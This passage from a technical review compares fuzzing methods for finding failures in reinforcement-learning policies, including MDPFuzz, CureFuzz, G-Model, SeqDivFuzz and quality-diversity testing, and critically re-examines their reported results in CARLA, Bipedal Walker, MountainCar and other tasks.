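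CureFuzz was presented five months before Mazouni and Gotlieb's list of faults in the MDPFuzz code. Unless its developers found and fixed the faults themselves, their experiments probably inherited them. In Bipedal Walker, the mutations that left inputs unchanged would have wasted tests for both fuzzers, so they are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. The faulty seed pool in Coop Navi is more serious, because it could make both fuzzers' results there uninformative about ordinary runs.

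The MDPFuzz baseline that CureFuzz beat performed about as well as it did in Pang and colleagues' original paper. It found a similar number of failures for CARLA's imitation-learning policy (86, against 88 in the original) and Bipedal Walker (126 against 124), more for ACAS Xu, and fewer for the other two policies.

But the replication's unguided fuzzer also easily beat MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu, so CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz there is not evidence that a fuzzer needs a novelty signal.

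He and colleagues did not include random testing either, so we can't tell from their results whether CureFuzz finds more failures than drawing starts at random for the same twelve hours. When Kang and colleagues made that comparison, CureFuzz found fewer failures on average than random testing in all three of their tasks, though the gap in CARLA was small compared with the variation between runs.

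## What other measures of novelty have been tried?

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz both calculate novelty from all the states in a run. Several other methods use less information. G-Model compares only final states. SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, compares each run with earlier ones while the run is in progress, so it can stop familiar runs early. Quality-diversity testing reduces each run to a few numbers chosen by the tester, and MASTest, a tool for teams of agents, simplifies their states to cells on a grid. Simpler descriptions are easier to compare, but they leave out differences that may matter.

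### New final states

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, introduced G-Model. It produces test inputs with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training starts from a test input x₀, such as the positions of the cars in a CARLA scene, and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

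As *t* grows, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_t becomes almost pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t and *t*. To produce a new input, the fuzzer starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise. The result resembles the training inputs without copying any of them.

Li and colleagues chose this generator to keep test inputs valid and to adapt easily to different tasks. Random changes to a traffic scene can put one car inside another, and a tester has to write a check for each such case. A model trained on valid scenes should mostly produce valid ones.

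On its own, such a generator would amount to random testing, so G-Model steers it towards inputs whose runs end in new final states. This conflicts somewhat with the aim of validity. Kang and colleagues describe the generated inputs as abnormal and deviating from what the model has learned. The further an input deviates from the training scenes, the less reason there is to assume it is solvable.

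Comparing final states takes little compute because each run contributes only one state. But generating an input takes one pass through the network for each step of noise removal, while MDPFuzz's mutation only needs some random numbers. The extra time could matter in fast tasks such as Coop Navi.

Li and colleagues tested G-Model on five benchmarks, including driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games, and reported that it found more diverse failures than earlier methods. In the CureFuzz experiments, G-Model also beat MDPFuzz on every policy except the one for ACAS Xu, but those results don't show how much of the advantage came from final-state novelty and how much from the generator.

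He and colleagues object that the final state does not show what happened in the hundreds of steps before it. A car that narrowly misses a truck and a car with a clear road can arrive at the same place at the same speed. Conversely, an uneventful drive can end in a new final state, because the car may be anywhere on its route when a CARLA run stops at the step limit.

A diffusion model can also learn from failures without any reward for novelty. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains one to produce sequences of sensor errors that make a self-driving system crash. In each round, the model generates a batch of error sequences and trains on those that came closer to a collision, so it needs no outside data. After training, it can generate errors for any initial traffic situation. The aim is to learn the full distribution of errors that cause collisions,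 which would include many kinds of failure. However, a model that trains on its own most successful outputs may start producing mostly one kind early in training.

### Stopping familiar runs early

Most fuzzers calculate novelty after a run has finished, but SeqDivFuzz does so during the run. It uses a Siamese network, which is two copies of one network that share weights. Each copy turns a sequence of states into a short list of numbers. Training brings the lists for similar sequences closer together and moves those for different sequences apart. If a run's list is close to those of earlier runs, the fuzzer saves time by stopping the run and trying another starting state.

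Whether early stopping finds more failures depends on how often the stopped runs would have failed. Suppose all runs take equally long and a share *F* of them would fail. The fuzzer stops a share *q* of runs after a fraction *s* of their length, and a share *f* of these stopped runs would have failed. Leaving aside the time the network takes, the fuzzer finds more failures per hour if

(F − qf) / (1 − q(1 − s)) > F,

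which simplifies to f < F(1 − s).

Suppose 2% of all runs would fail if completed, and the fuzzer stops half of all runs a quarter of the way through. If none of the stopped runs would have failed, it finds 60% more failures in the same time than without early stopping. If 1% of the stopped runs would have failed, the gain falls to 20%, and at 1.5% it disappears. If the number of tests is fixed instead of the time, early stopping cannot increase the number of failures found, unless only completed runs count as tests.

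Similarity to earlier runs is weak evidence that a run will end safely. When a starting state has high sensitivity, a run from it and a run from a slightly changed version may look alike for most of their length, so SeqDivFuzz could stop the second run before it fails. Stopping a run early also leaves its total reward incomplete, which makes it harder to judge whether its starting state is worse than its parent. These losses matter less to a tester who wants varied failures, because many of the missed failures would have been near-copies.

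*Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents IIFuzzing, a fuzzer that stops runs for a different reason. It learns patterns in sequences of interactions and actions, and stops a run if it predicts that the run will not fail. This directly targets a low *f* in the formula above. In four common test configurations, IIFuzzing found 16.7 to 54.5% more failures than recent fuzzers in the same time, and the failures were also more varied. Saving 14 to 35% of a fuzzer's testing time without losing any failures would give the same increase in failures found.

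SeqDivFuzz's stopping rule may end a dangerous run because it resembles earlier ones. IIFuzzing's rule may end a new kind of run that looks harmless, because a predictor trained on known failures may miss the early signs of an unknown one.

### One input for each kind of behaviour

Quality diversity methods search for many different solutions to a problem and try to find the best one of each kind. In robotics, for example, they can find policies that leave a maze by different routes. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) adapted these methods to policy testing. The policy stays fixed, the solutions are starting states, and the best starting state is the one from which the policy earns the least reward. Kang and colleagues call this method QDFuzz.

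The tester first chooses a behaviour, usually two numbers that describe how the policy acted in a run. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues used the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. For each behaviour *b*, the search looks for

x*(b) = argmin r(x), over all starting states x whose runs show behaviour b,

where r(x) is the total reward of the run from *x*.

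MAP-Elites, the main algorithm they tested, divides the space of behaviours into a grid and works as follows:

1. Run the policy from random starting states and place each starting state in the cell that matches its run's behaviour.
2. Pick stored starting states and mutate them.
3. Run the policy from each mutated state, and record the behaviour, the total reward and the oracle's result.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the new state there. If it is occupied, keep whichever state led to the lower reward.

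Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out. The state in a cell is called its elite.

A made-up example shows how this differs from keeping every run of low density. Position ranges from −1 to 1, with the landing pad at 0, and speed ranges from 0 to 1. The grid has three columns (left below −0.2, right above 0.2, and centre between them) and two rows (slow below 0.5, fast otherwise). For comparison, a density rule keeps a run only if no earlier run touched down within 0.15 of it in both position and speed.

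| Run | Position | Speed | Total reward | Cell | Grid | Density rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 250 | Centre, slow | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 180 | Centre, slow | Replace run 1 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 140 | Right, slow | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 200 | Right, slow | Reject | Keep |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −100 (crash) | Right, slow | Replace run 3 | Reject |
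| 6 | −0.50 | 0.70 | 120 | Left, fast | Keep | Keep |

The grid keeps runs 2, 5 and 6, and the density rule keeps runs 1, 3, 4 and 6. The density rule rejects the crash because run 3 touched down in almost the same way. The grid keeps the crash because it earned less reward than run 3, so the search can mutate the crash's starting state to look for crashes nearby. The grid can hold at most six starting states, while the density rule's pool can keep growing.

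MDPFuzz would also keep run 2 if that run's reward was lower than its parent's, but it would never mutate the starting state of run 5.

The grid has drawbacks too. Run 4 touched down well to the right of run 3 and more slowly, but the grid discards it because both fall in the same cell. Only one could remain even if they led to different kinds of failure. Finer cells would reduce this problem, but the number of cells grows quickly with how many numbers describe each run. Two numbers with 50 bins each give 2,500 cells, while ten would give about 10¹⁷.

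Mazouni and colleagues also tested Novelty Search, which ignores reward and scores a run by its average distance to the three nearest behaviours. In the example, the safe landing in run 6 would score 0.86 compared with the five earlier runs, while the crash in run 5 would score only 0.34 compared with the four before it, so Novelty Search would favour the safe landing.

### Does choosing the behaviour by hand help?

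Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows how many failures each method found relative to random testing.

| Method | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | Up to 206% more | 30% more | Up to 12% more |
| Novelty Search | Up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | About the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

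Only MAP-Elites beat random testing in all three tasks. Novelty Search's results varied widely between repetitions, and Mazouni and colleagues advise against using it alone.

MDPFuzz beat random testing in Taxi in the later replication but not in the earlier study, possibly because the earlier study counted only distinct failing inputs. Taxi has a limited number of starting states and the mutation changes one value by 1, so a fuzzer can easily test the same start twice.

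Mazouni and colleagues suspected that poor settings for the Gaussian mixtures had limited MDPFuzz's performance in Lunar Lander. The replication's parameter study makes this less likely. A better explanation is that the search was drawn to the safe landings with low rewards that Lin and colleagues mapped. A grid should limit this effect, since a safe run with a low reward competes only with runs that land in a similar way.

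Novelty Search did well in Lunar Lander without using reward, which suggests new behaviour can be a useful guide there. But unlike MDPFuzz, both quality-diversity methods can keep starting states that led to failure and mutate them. Since Lunar Lander's failures are clustered, this alone could produce many more failures. The experiment did not include a fuzzer that mutated failures without measuring behaviour, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from novelty.

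The evidence for greater variety comes mainly from Lunar Lander, where MAP-Elites' failures filled 189% more cells than random testing's, and Novelty Search's filled 138% more. In the other two tasks, neither method differed significantly from random testing on this measure. The increases in Lunar Lander are close to the increases in the number of failures. This is to be expected, because the grid has 2,500 cells and random testing was expected to find only about 25 failures, so most additional failures would fill a new cell unless they were nearly identical to earlier ones.

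Counting cells also favours MAP-Elites, because the search tries to fill the same kind of grid. Mazouni and colleagues therefore also measured the distances between final states. In Lunar Lander, the final states of failures found by the quality-diversity methods were up to 30% closer together than those found by random testing. They interpret this as the spacecraft touching down in many places but later hitting the same edge of the landscape. Whether these failures count as varied depends on whether the policy made its mistake during the touchdown or afterwards.

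Novelty Search's results depend heavily on the choice of behaviour. In Bipedal Walker, Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of numbers, including the robot's distance from the goal, the angle of its body, the force on its joints and how often both feet left the ground. Depending on the pair, Novelty Search found from about 20% fewer to 90% more failures than random testing. MAP-Elites always found more, by 11.5% to 30%. A tester with a new task would not know in advance which pair to choose.

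In a later journal article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues also cover random environments, where one starting state can lead to different runs. They use this randomness to define a general description of behaviour that doesn't have to be designed for each task. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) examines a general grid for keeping a set of tests varied. A general description saves the tester work but may miss details that matter in a particular task.

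### Novelty in a team

A team's combination of actions can be new even if each agent's own behaviour is familiar. In Coop Navi, for example, two agents may each follow a path they have taken many times, but at moments that put them on a collision course for the first time. MASTest therefore uses both individual and team diversity. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation*.

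According to Kang and colleagues, MASTest uses a grid to simplify the states before comparing the agents' behaviour. If the grid divided Coop Navi's area into 10 × 10 cells, one agent would have 100 possible positions and three agents together would have a million. A fuzzer could soon reach every individual position but not every combination. A grid also hides small distances, so it can't show whether two agents in the same cell collided or narrowly missed each other.

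In addition to using diversity, MASTest changes the agents' actions at states it classifies as critical. The resulting failures show that the team cannot recover from certain mistakes, which the policies might never make on their own.

Ma and colleagues compared MASTest with other methods in Coop Navi and the strategy game StarCraft II. The failing scenarios MASTest found were on average 30 to 104% farther apart in Coop Navi, and 74 to 370% farther apart in StarCraft II, than those the other methods found. MASTest also found 71 to 300% more failure patterns in Coop Navi and 50 to 500% more in StarCraft II, but the numbers of patterns may be small. For example, 12 patterns compared with 7 and 3 would give almost exactly the Coop Navi range, and 6 compared with 4 and 1 would give the StarCraft II range.

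### Three drives under four measures

Suppose a fuzzer has already run one uneventful 100-step drive in CARLA and then runs three more. The table shows which of the three would probably count as new under each measure. The hand-chosen behaviour here is the car's average speed and its average distance from the centre of the lane.

| Next drive | Starting state | First half of the run | Final state | Hand-chosen averages |
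|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same start, but the car hits another in the last ten steps | Familiar | Familiar | New | Familiar |
| Nearly the same start, but the car narrowly misses another at step 30, then arrives as before | Familiar | New | Familiar | Familiar |
| An uneventful drive on another road | New | New | New | Familiar |

A tester looking for failures would want the fuzzer to keep the near miss and ignore the uneventful drive, but none of the four measures does both. Comparing the first half of the run keeps the near miss, but also the uneventful drive. The averages correctly give little weight to the other road, but like CureFuzz's average, they also fail to pick out the near miss.

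*DiCriTest*, a testing framework for decision-making agents, searches scenario parameters and the agent's behaviour together to find scenarios that are both varied and critical. It reduces the number of parameter dimensions, divides the remaining space into cubes, and looks for cubes that contain such scenarios. It then alternates between making small changes to known scenarios and exploring more widely. If the measure of criticality reflects danger, this should favour near misses over uneventful drives.

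Quality-diversity testing could achieve something similar if the tester chose the smallest distance to another vehicle as one of the behaviours. The near miss would then fall in a different cell from the two uneventful drives. But a fuzzer with access to this distance could also search directly for drives that minimise it, without measuring novelty. The grid would still help find near misses at different speeds or in different kinds of traffic.

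## Which fuzzer finds the most failures under equal conditions?

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz, QDFuzz and random testing. MDPFuzz found the most failures on average in all three tasks, but its lead over random testing was clear only in Bipedal Walker. In MountainCar the two found nearly the same number of failures, and in CARLA the results varied too much between repetitions to rank the fuzzers confidently.

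The team ran every campaign five times, giving each method twelve hours per campaign on the same hardware. They chose policies that rarely fail from random starts, because differences between fuzzers would be hard to see if every method found failures easily.

| | MountainCar | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the policy | 134,000 | 690,000 | 1.5 million |
| Failures in 1,000 random starts | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
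| Numbers a mutation can change | 1 | 15 | 63 |
| Starts in the initial seed pool | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A run fails if | The car is not out of the valley within 200 steps | The robot falls within 300 steps | The car collides, or has not arrived within 200 steps |

The counts include only failures that a second, more reliable policy avoided from the same starting state. The comparison leaves out methods without usable public code and methods for teams of agents, such as MASTest. It also lacks white-box fuzzers such as DRLFuzz, which, according to Lin and colleagues, uses the policy network's gradients to mutate starting states.

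The next table gives the average number of failures, the number of tests and the yield.

| Method | MountainCar | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.19%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.61%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.02%) |
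| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.81%) |

### Speed or better-chosen tests?

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its light design and high speed. These cannot explain its lead over random testing, which ran more tests in every task. The next table separates the effect of the number of tests from that of the yield (failures per test) by dividing MDPFuzz's results by each other method's. In each cell, the ratio of tests times the ratio of yields equals the ratio of failures, apart from rounding.

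| MDPFuzz compared with | MountainCar | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.71 × 1.44 = 1.02 | 0.81 × 1.84 = 1.49 | 0.80 × 2.31 = 1.85 |
| QDFuzz | 0.99 × 1.09 = 1.07 | 2.7 × 0.60 = 1.6 | 0.88 × 1.70 = 1.49 |
| G-Model | 1.8 × 2.7 = 4.8 | 3.6 × 3.2 = 11 | 0.80 × 1.93 = 1.55 |
| CureFuzz | 5.2 × 1.1 = 5.6 | 4.1 × 2.9 = 12 | 0.86 × 2.41 = 2.08 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 5.1 × 1.1 = 5.6 | 48 × 2.5 = 123 | 0.92 × 4.09 = 3.78 |

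In CARLA, MDPFuzz ran the fewest tests of all six methods, so it led only because a larger share of its tests failed. In Bipedal Walker, it beat QDFuzz only because it ran tests faster, since QDFuzz's tests failed more often. In MountainCar, it led CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz almost entirely because it ran more tests, but those two fuzzers also stopped long before the twelve hours were up.

MDPFuzz's lead over random testing in MountainCar could easily be luck. It found 130 more failures on average, but the standard deviations between repetitions were about 105 and 155. Luck is not a plausible explanation in Bipedal Walker, where MDPFuzz led by 3,919 failures and the standard deviations were about 1,090 for MDPFuzz and 70 for random testing.

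Kang and colleagues report a statistically significant lead for MDPFuzz over every other method. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. With only five pairs, the two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so they probably pooled the three tasks. If so, the test supports an overall lead but not a lead in each task.

### Was the density model switched on?

Kang and colleagues do not say whether their updated version of MDPFuzz kept the density model, its only novelty signal.

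The phrase "updated version" fits either reading. Mazouni and Gotlieb released their reimplementation as a Python package, and according to its PyPI page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, the same fuzzer class can run with or without the Gaussian mixtures.

The running times offer some evidence. In the 2026 comparison, MDPFuzz took about 0.12 seconds per test in Bipedal Walker, in total. He and colleagues had measured 0.97 seconds for the original code's analysis alone, so the comparison can't have used the original density calculation at its original speed. But everything ran faster in 2026. Random testing took 0.097 seconds per test in Bipedal Walker, whereas Pang and colleagues had needed 6.5. A rewritten density calculation could also have been much faster.

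Relative times are a better guide. In the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb, the density model more than doubled the total time in every task except CARLA. In the 2026 comparison, MDPFuzz took only 24% longer per test than random testing in Bipedal Walker and 40% longer in MountainCar. The extra runs that measure sensitivity could account for much of the difference. Lin and colleagues left the density model on in MountainCar and found MDPFuzz ten times slower per test than random testing.

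The MountainCar figures are closer in absolute terms. MDPFuzz's extra time per test was 0.028 seconds in the 2026 comparison and 0.045 seconds in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so an efficient density model might just account for the difference.

Kang and colleagues also describe MDPFuzz's guidance as "sensitivity-driven" and as adding minimal overhead, which fits the version without density, but elsewhere in the paper they say it uses Gaussian mixtures. The density model was probably off, but neither the timings nor the paper's wording confirms this. Their released code should show which setting they used.

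If MDPFuzz's density model was off, the fuzzer that found the most failures ran without density guidance. If the model was on, we can still learn little about density guidance from the result, because the comparison doesn't include MDPFuzz without it.

### Why CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures

In Bipedal Walker, CureFuzz averaged 1,000 failures over five repetitions, with a spread of 0.0%. Chance alone should have moved each count up or down by about 32. The number of tests varied by 2.5%. These results are consistent with a fuzzer that stops at its thousandth failure, because the number of tests needed to get there would vary by about 3%.

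The initial seed pool for this task also held 1,000 starts. An obvious explanation is that the fuzzer drops each start once a mutation of it has failed, and stops when the pool is empty. Kang and colleagues similarly report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively and ran out of things to explore within four hours in MountainCar and eight in Bipedal Walker.

CureFuzz also seemed to hit a ceiling in another set of runs. When the team tested six retrained versions of the Bipedal Walker policy, CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 failures in each, while MDPFuzz found between 6,763 and 11,702. It is unclear why this ceiling was near 800 and not 1,000.

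One failure per start cannot be the whole rule, because in MountainCar CureFuzz found only 1,045 failures from 10,000 starts, running 8.6 tests per start. A rule that drops a start after its first failure or after nine attempts would give almost exactly these numbers. But CureFuzz ran 87 tests per start in Bipedal Walker, so the limit on attempts would have to differ between tasks.

In MountainCar, SeqDivFuzz's counts of tests and failures were both within 0.5% of CureFuzz's. Such close agreement is unlikely to be chance, because the two fuzzers measure novelty very differently. The rule for discarding seeds probably determined both results, with little influence from the novelty measures.

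The pseudo-code by He and colleagues has no such rule. It only adds starts to the pool, and it stops only when time runs out. The rule may come from the released code. soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ* builds on the original MDPFuzz repository, and in the 2022 experiments the unguided version of MDPFuzz also ran out of seeds, contrary to its pseudo-code. A limit on seeds is therefore likely, but only the code could confirm it.

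Such a rule would lower CureFuzz's yield as well as its total. The starts that fail soonest would leave the pool first, and the fuzzer would spend the rest of its time on starts that are harder to make fail. That could be why CureFuzz's yield in Bipedal Walker (1.14%) was below random testing's (1.81%). The results in the two faster tasks are therefore poor evidence of how well curiosity guides a fuzzer.

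The early stop also makes CureFuzz look slower than it was. Kang and colleagues attribute its slowness to the computation needed to train its predictor network. But if CureFuzz stopped within eight hours in Bipedal Walker, it ran at least 10,900 tests an hour, compared with 29,900 for MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz ran 4.1 times as many tests in total, and speed would account for at most a factor of 2.7. In MountainCar, the total differed by a factor of 5.2, and speed would account for at most a factor of 1.7.

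### Who is ahead after a few hours?

Final counts don't show when each fuzzer found its failures, so Kang and colleagues also plotted failures found against time and measured the area under the curve. This area is larger for a fuzzer that finds its failures early. Random testing finds failures at a steady pace, so its area in Bipedal Walker should be about 8,026 × 12 / 2, or 48,156, which is close to the reported 48,439.

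QDFuzz's area was 54,275, although it ended with 696 fewer failures than random testing, so it must have been ahead for part of the campaign and fallen behind later. The same happened in MountainCar, where QDFuzz's area was 36,556 and random testing's was 35,330. A tester with only a few hours might therefore do better with QDFuzz than with random testing. MDPFuzz had the largest area in every task.

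The reported areas under the failure curves are too small for the two fuzzers that stopped early. CureFuzz found its 1,045 MountainCar failures within four hours, so the remaining eight hours alone should add 8,360 to its area, but the reported total is 943. The calculation evidently ends when the fuzzer stops. In Bipedal Walker, Kang and colleagues report an area for MDPFuzz more than 600 times that of SeqDivFuzz. If SeqDivFuzz's curve were extended flat to the twelfth hour, the factor would be at most about 200.

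They also counted the mutations needed to trigger each failure. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz needed about one on average, while G-Model needed nearly 1,000 iterations. The measure seems to count only the steps between an initial start and the failing one, and to ignore mutations that did not lead to a failure. It cannot include every test, because at a yield of 1.31% MDPFuzz ran 76 tests for each failure it found.

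On that reading, the figure helps explain the near tie in MountainCar. Most failures were a single small change away from one of 10,000 random starts, so the fuzzer had little chance to build on partial successes.

### The large spread in CARLA

Over five repetitions in CARLA, MDPFuzz averaged 291 failures, with a standard deviation of 160. The 95% confidence interval for its difference from random testing ranges from about 65 fewer failures to 335 more. About a dozen repetitions would give a good chance of confirming a lead of the size observed.

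Failure counts varied most for the four fuzzers that mutate stored starts, with standard deviations of 42 to 68% of their averages. The figure was 4.5% for random testing and 9.4% for G-Model, neither of which mutates stored starts. If MDPFuzz's tests were independent of each other, its count would vary by only about 5%.

With 100 initial starts and fewer than 2,000 tests, a mutating fuzzer's success probably depends on whether it happens to find a few starts close to failures, which it can then return to repeatedly.

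MDPFuzz's number of tests also varied by 33%, compared with less than 4% for every other method, although a fixed time should allow a nearly fixed number of tests. A repetition that adds many starts to the pool needs more runs to measure sensitivity, which may explain part of the variation. Kang and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

G-Model's smaller lead over random testing in CARLA, 188 failures to 157, is the more reliable one because each method's results varied little between runs. Each CARLA test takes about 18 seconds, so the time G-Model takes to generate a start hardly matters, and it ran as many tests as random testing. In the two faster tasks, it ran fewer tests and had a lower yield.

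In CARLA, SeqDivFuzz ran 13% fewer tests than random testing, and its yield was a little over half as high. These results are surprising because SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping familiar runs early, so it ought to benefit most from a slow simulator. The low yield would make sense if it stopped some runs that were about to fail.

### Thousands of "unique" failures

Kang and colleagues count a failure as unique if its starting state or run differs at all from those of other failures. When the starting state consists of continuous measurements, this rule excludes little more than exact repeats. It seems to have removed few failures from the random-testing results, where 0.91%, 1.81% and 6.61% of tests found unique failures, close to the overall failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% that the team had measured beforehand.

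In MountainCar, the extreme case, the fuzzers could change only the car's starting position, so many of MDPFuzz's 5,861 unique failures must have starting positions a tiny distance apart.

The rule favours a fuzzer that returns to the same weak spot. Suppose the pool in Bipedal Walker holds 1,000 starts, and one is 100 times as sensitive as each of the others. MDPFuzz would use it for 9% of its tests, or about 32,700. If a tenth of these failed, this start would produce about 3,270 unique failures, most of MDPFuzz's lead over random testing.

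Before grouping similar failures to measure variety, the team compressed them to fewer dimensions. It chose the number of groups with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. In MountainCar, every method's failures fell into two groups of runs and two or three groups of starts. The other tasks gave these averages:

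| Method | Bipedal Walker, starts | Bipedal Walker, runs | CARLA, starts | CARLA, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found 49% more failures than random testing in Bipedal Walker, but they fell into slightly fewer groups of runs. In CARLA, its 291 failures fell into two groups, whereas random testing's 157 fell into about six. A tester who wants to know the different ways a policy fails may learn more from random testing.

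The group counts are also a poor measure of how widely failures are spread. The silhouette coefficient needs at least two groups, so 2.0 is probably the lowest possible value, and 20 of the 36 averages across the three tasks are exactly 2.0. Random testing scores 2.0 for starting states in every task, even though it draws from the whole range of starts. Evenly spread failures form no clear groups, so they can get a lower count than a few tight clusters.

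This weakens CureFuzz's result of 12 groups of starts in CARLA, which looks like the best result for a novelty signal in the comparison. SeqDivFuzz's eight groups in Bipedal Walker come from only 97 failures, and their number varied by 75% between repetitions.

Kang and colleagues' own figures do not support their claim that SeqDivFuzz is especially good at finding varied failure behaviour. SeqDivFuzz never had the most groups of runs, and in Bipedal Walker it had the fewest. In their significance test, all six methods tied for starting states, but random testing, QDFuzz and G-Model did better than the other three, including SeqDivFuzz, for the course of the run.

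### Do the fuzzers find different failures?

In all three tasks, the starting states that led to failures hardly overlapped between methods. Kang and colleagues conclude that the methods explore different regions and recommend combining them, for example by using MDPFuzz to find many failures and QDFuzz to find varied ones.

That may be good advice, but exact overlap is weak evidence for it. Two random-testing campaigns with different random numbers would also share almost no starts in a space of 15 continuous dimensions, even though they explore the same region in the same way. The comparison needs the overlap between repetitions of a single method as a baseline. Pooling the failures of all methods and then grouping them would be more informative, because it would show whether one method finds groups that the others miss.

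If the overlap instead refers to the initial starts from which the failures descend, it conflicts with the simplest explanation of CureFuzz's 1,000 failures, which is that each of the 1,000 initial starts in Bipedal Walker produced one failure. Under that explanation, CureFuzz's set would contain every initial start that led any other fuzzer to a failure, and the overlap would be large.

### Why the earlier rankings were different

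In 2024, He and colleagues reported that CureFuzz found 658 failures in Bipedal Walker and MDPFuzz found 126. Two years later, MDPFuzz led by 11,945 to 1,000. The simulator's speed may explain much of this reversal. CureFuzz stopped after 87,379 tests because it reached the limit on seeds. At the pace of the 2022 experiments, that many tests would have taken more than six days, so a twelve-hour campaign would never have reached the limit.

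MDPFuzz had also changed. It ran 54 times as many tests as in the experiments by Pang and colleagues, and its yield rose from 1.88% to 3.32%. The old yield is barely higher than the 1.81% that random testing achieved in 2026. This suggests that CureFuzz was originally compared with a weak version of MDPFuzz in Bipedal Walker, although the policies and oracles may differ slightly between the experiments. The repaired mutations and the probable removal of density guidance could both have contributed to the improvement, but the comparison can't show how much each did.

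These explanations do not cover CARLA, where MDPFuzz also overtook CureFuzz. CureFuzz ran more tests there, and Kang and colleagues report no early stop. The policy, the inputs and the definition of failure all differed from those used in 2024. Given the spread between repetitions, the difference between 291 and 140 failures could also be due to chance.

G-Model fell from 281 failures to a distant fourth place in Bipedal Walker, partly for a similar reason. It needed about 0.33 seconds more per test than random testing, which adds little to a six-second test but is more than three times the length of a 0.1-second test. Its yield also fell below MDPFuzz's. The check with a second policy may have removed some of its failures, because its generator is designed to find abnormal starts.

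QDFuzz's results agree better with its developers' own, which also showed a higher yield than random testing in Bipedal Walker.

MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing, but its failures in CARLA lacked variety. Both results match the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb.

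## What failures turned up in driving, games and control, and were they the policy's fault?

Fuzzers have found a car that drives straight into a fence, aircraft and game agents that collide, and a robot that falls both forwards and backwards. The policy is at fault only if the starting state was solvable. In 2022, Pang and colleagues mostly asserted that the starting states were solvable. Later work tests this by running a second policy from the same start, or by comparing the policy's results on easier and harder versions of a task. Most of the failing starts seem to have been solvable, although in some tasks the definition of failure almost guarantees it.

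### From a fence to a backward fall

Pang and colleagues describe one CARLA failure step by step. MDPFuzz had shifted and turned the vehicles in the scene, including the car under test, which started at rest and wasn't touching anything. The policy accelerated without adjusting the steering, and after five seconds the car hit a fence. It could have avoided the crash by turning left, reversing or staying still. At ten frames per second, the policy made the same bad decision about 50 times in a row, whereas the errors in the forced-steering experiment were momentary and the car usually recovered from them.

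In ACAS Xu, the policy chooses between advice such as "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. The failures are collisions between aircraft. In Coop Navi, the agents collide on the way to their landmarks.

In Bipedal Walker, Kang and colleagues took two failing runs from each of two groups of similar runs and used heatmaps to show how much each input contributed to the policy's decisions. In one group, the robot moved slowly, lost its footing and fell forwards. In the other, it tipped back, failed to regain support and fell backwards. These two weaknesses might need separate fixes, but four runs are too few to establish that each group has its own cause. The heatmaps also describe only how the robot fell, not why training left the policy unable to prevent it.

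### When doing nothing is a solution

Pang and colleagues state that all the starting states that led to failures were solvable. They did not check this by running a second policy, but gave a different argument for each task.

| Task | What MDPFuzz changes | Why the start should be solvable |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Positions and angles of all vehicles | CARLA's own check accepts it, the tested car starts at rest, and other vehicles do not cause crashes |
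| ACAS Xu | Positions and speeds of the aircraft | Speeds stay within the normal range, and the team excluded unsolvable starts |
| Coop Navi | Positions of the three agents | The agents start apart and at rest, and the environment's check accepts it |
| Bipedal Walker | Order of ground types | The first 20 frames are flat, and so is a stretch between any two hurdles |

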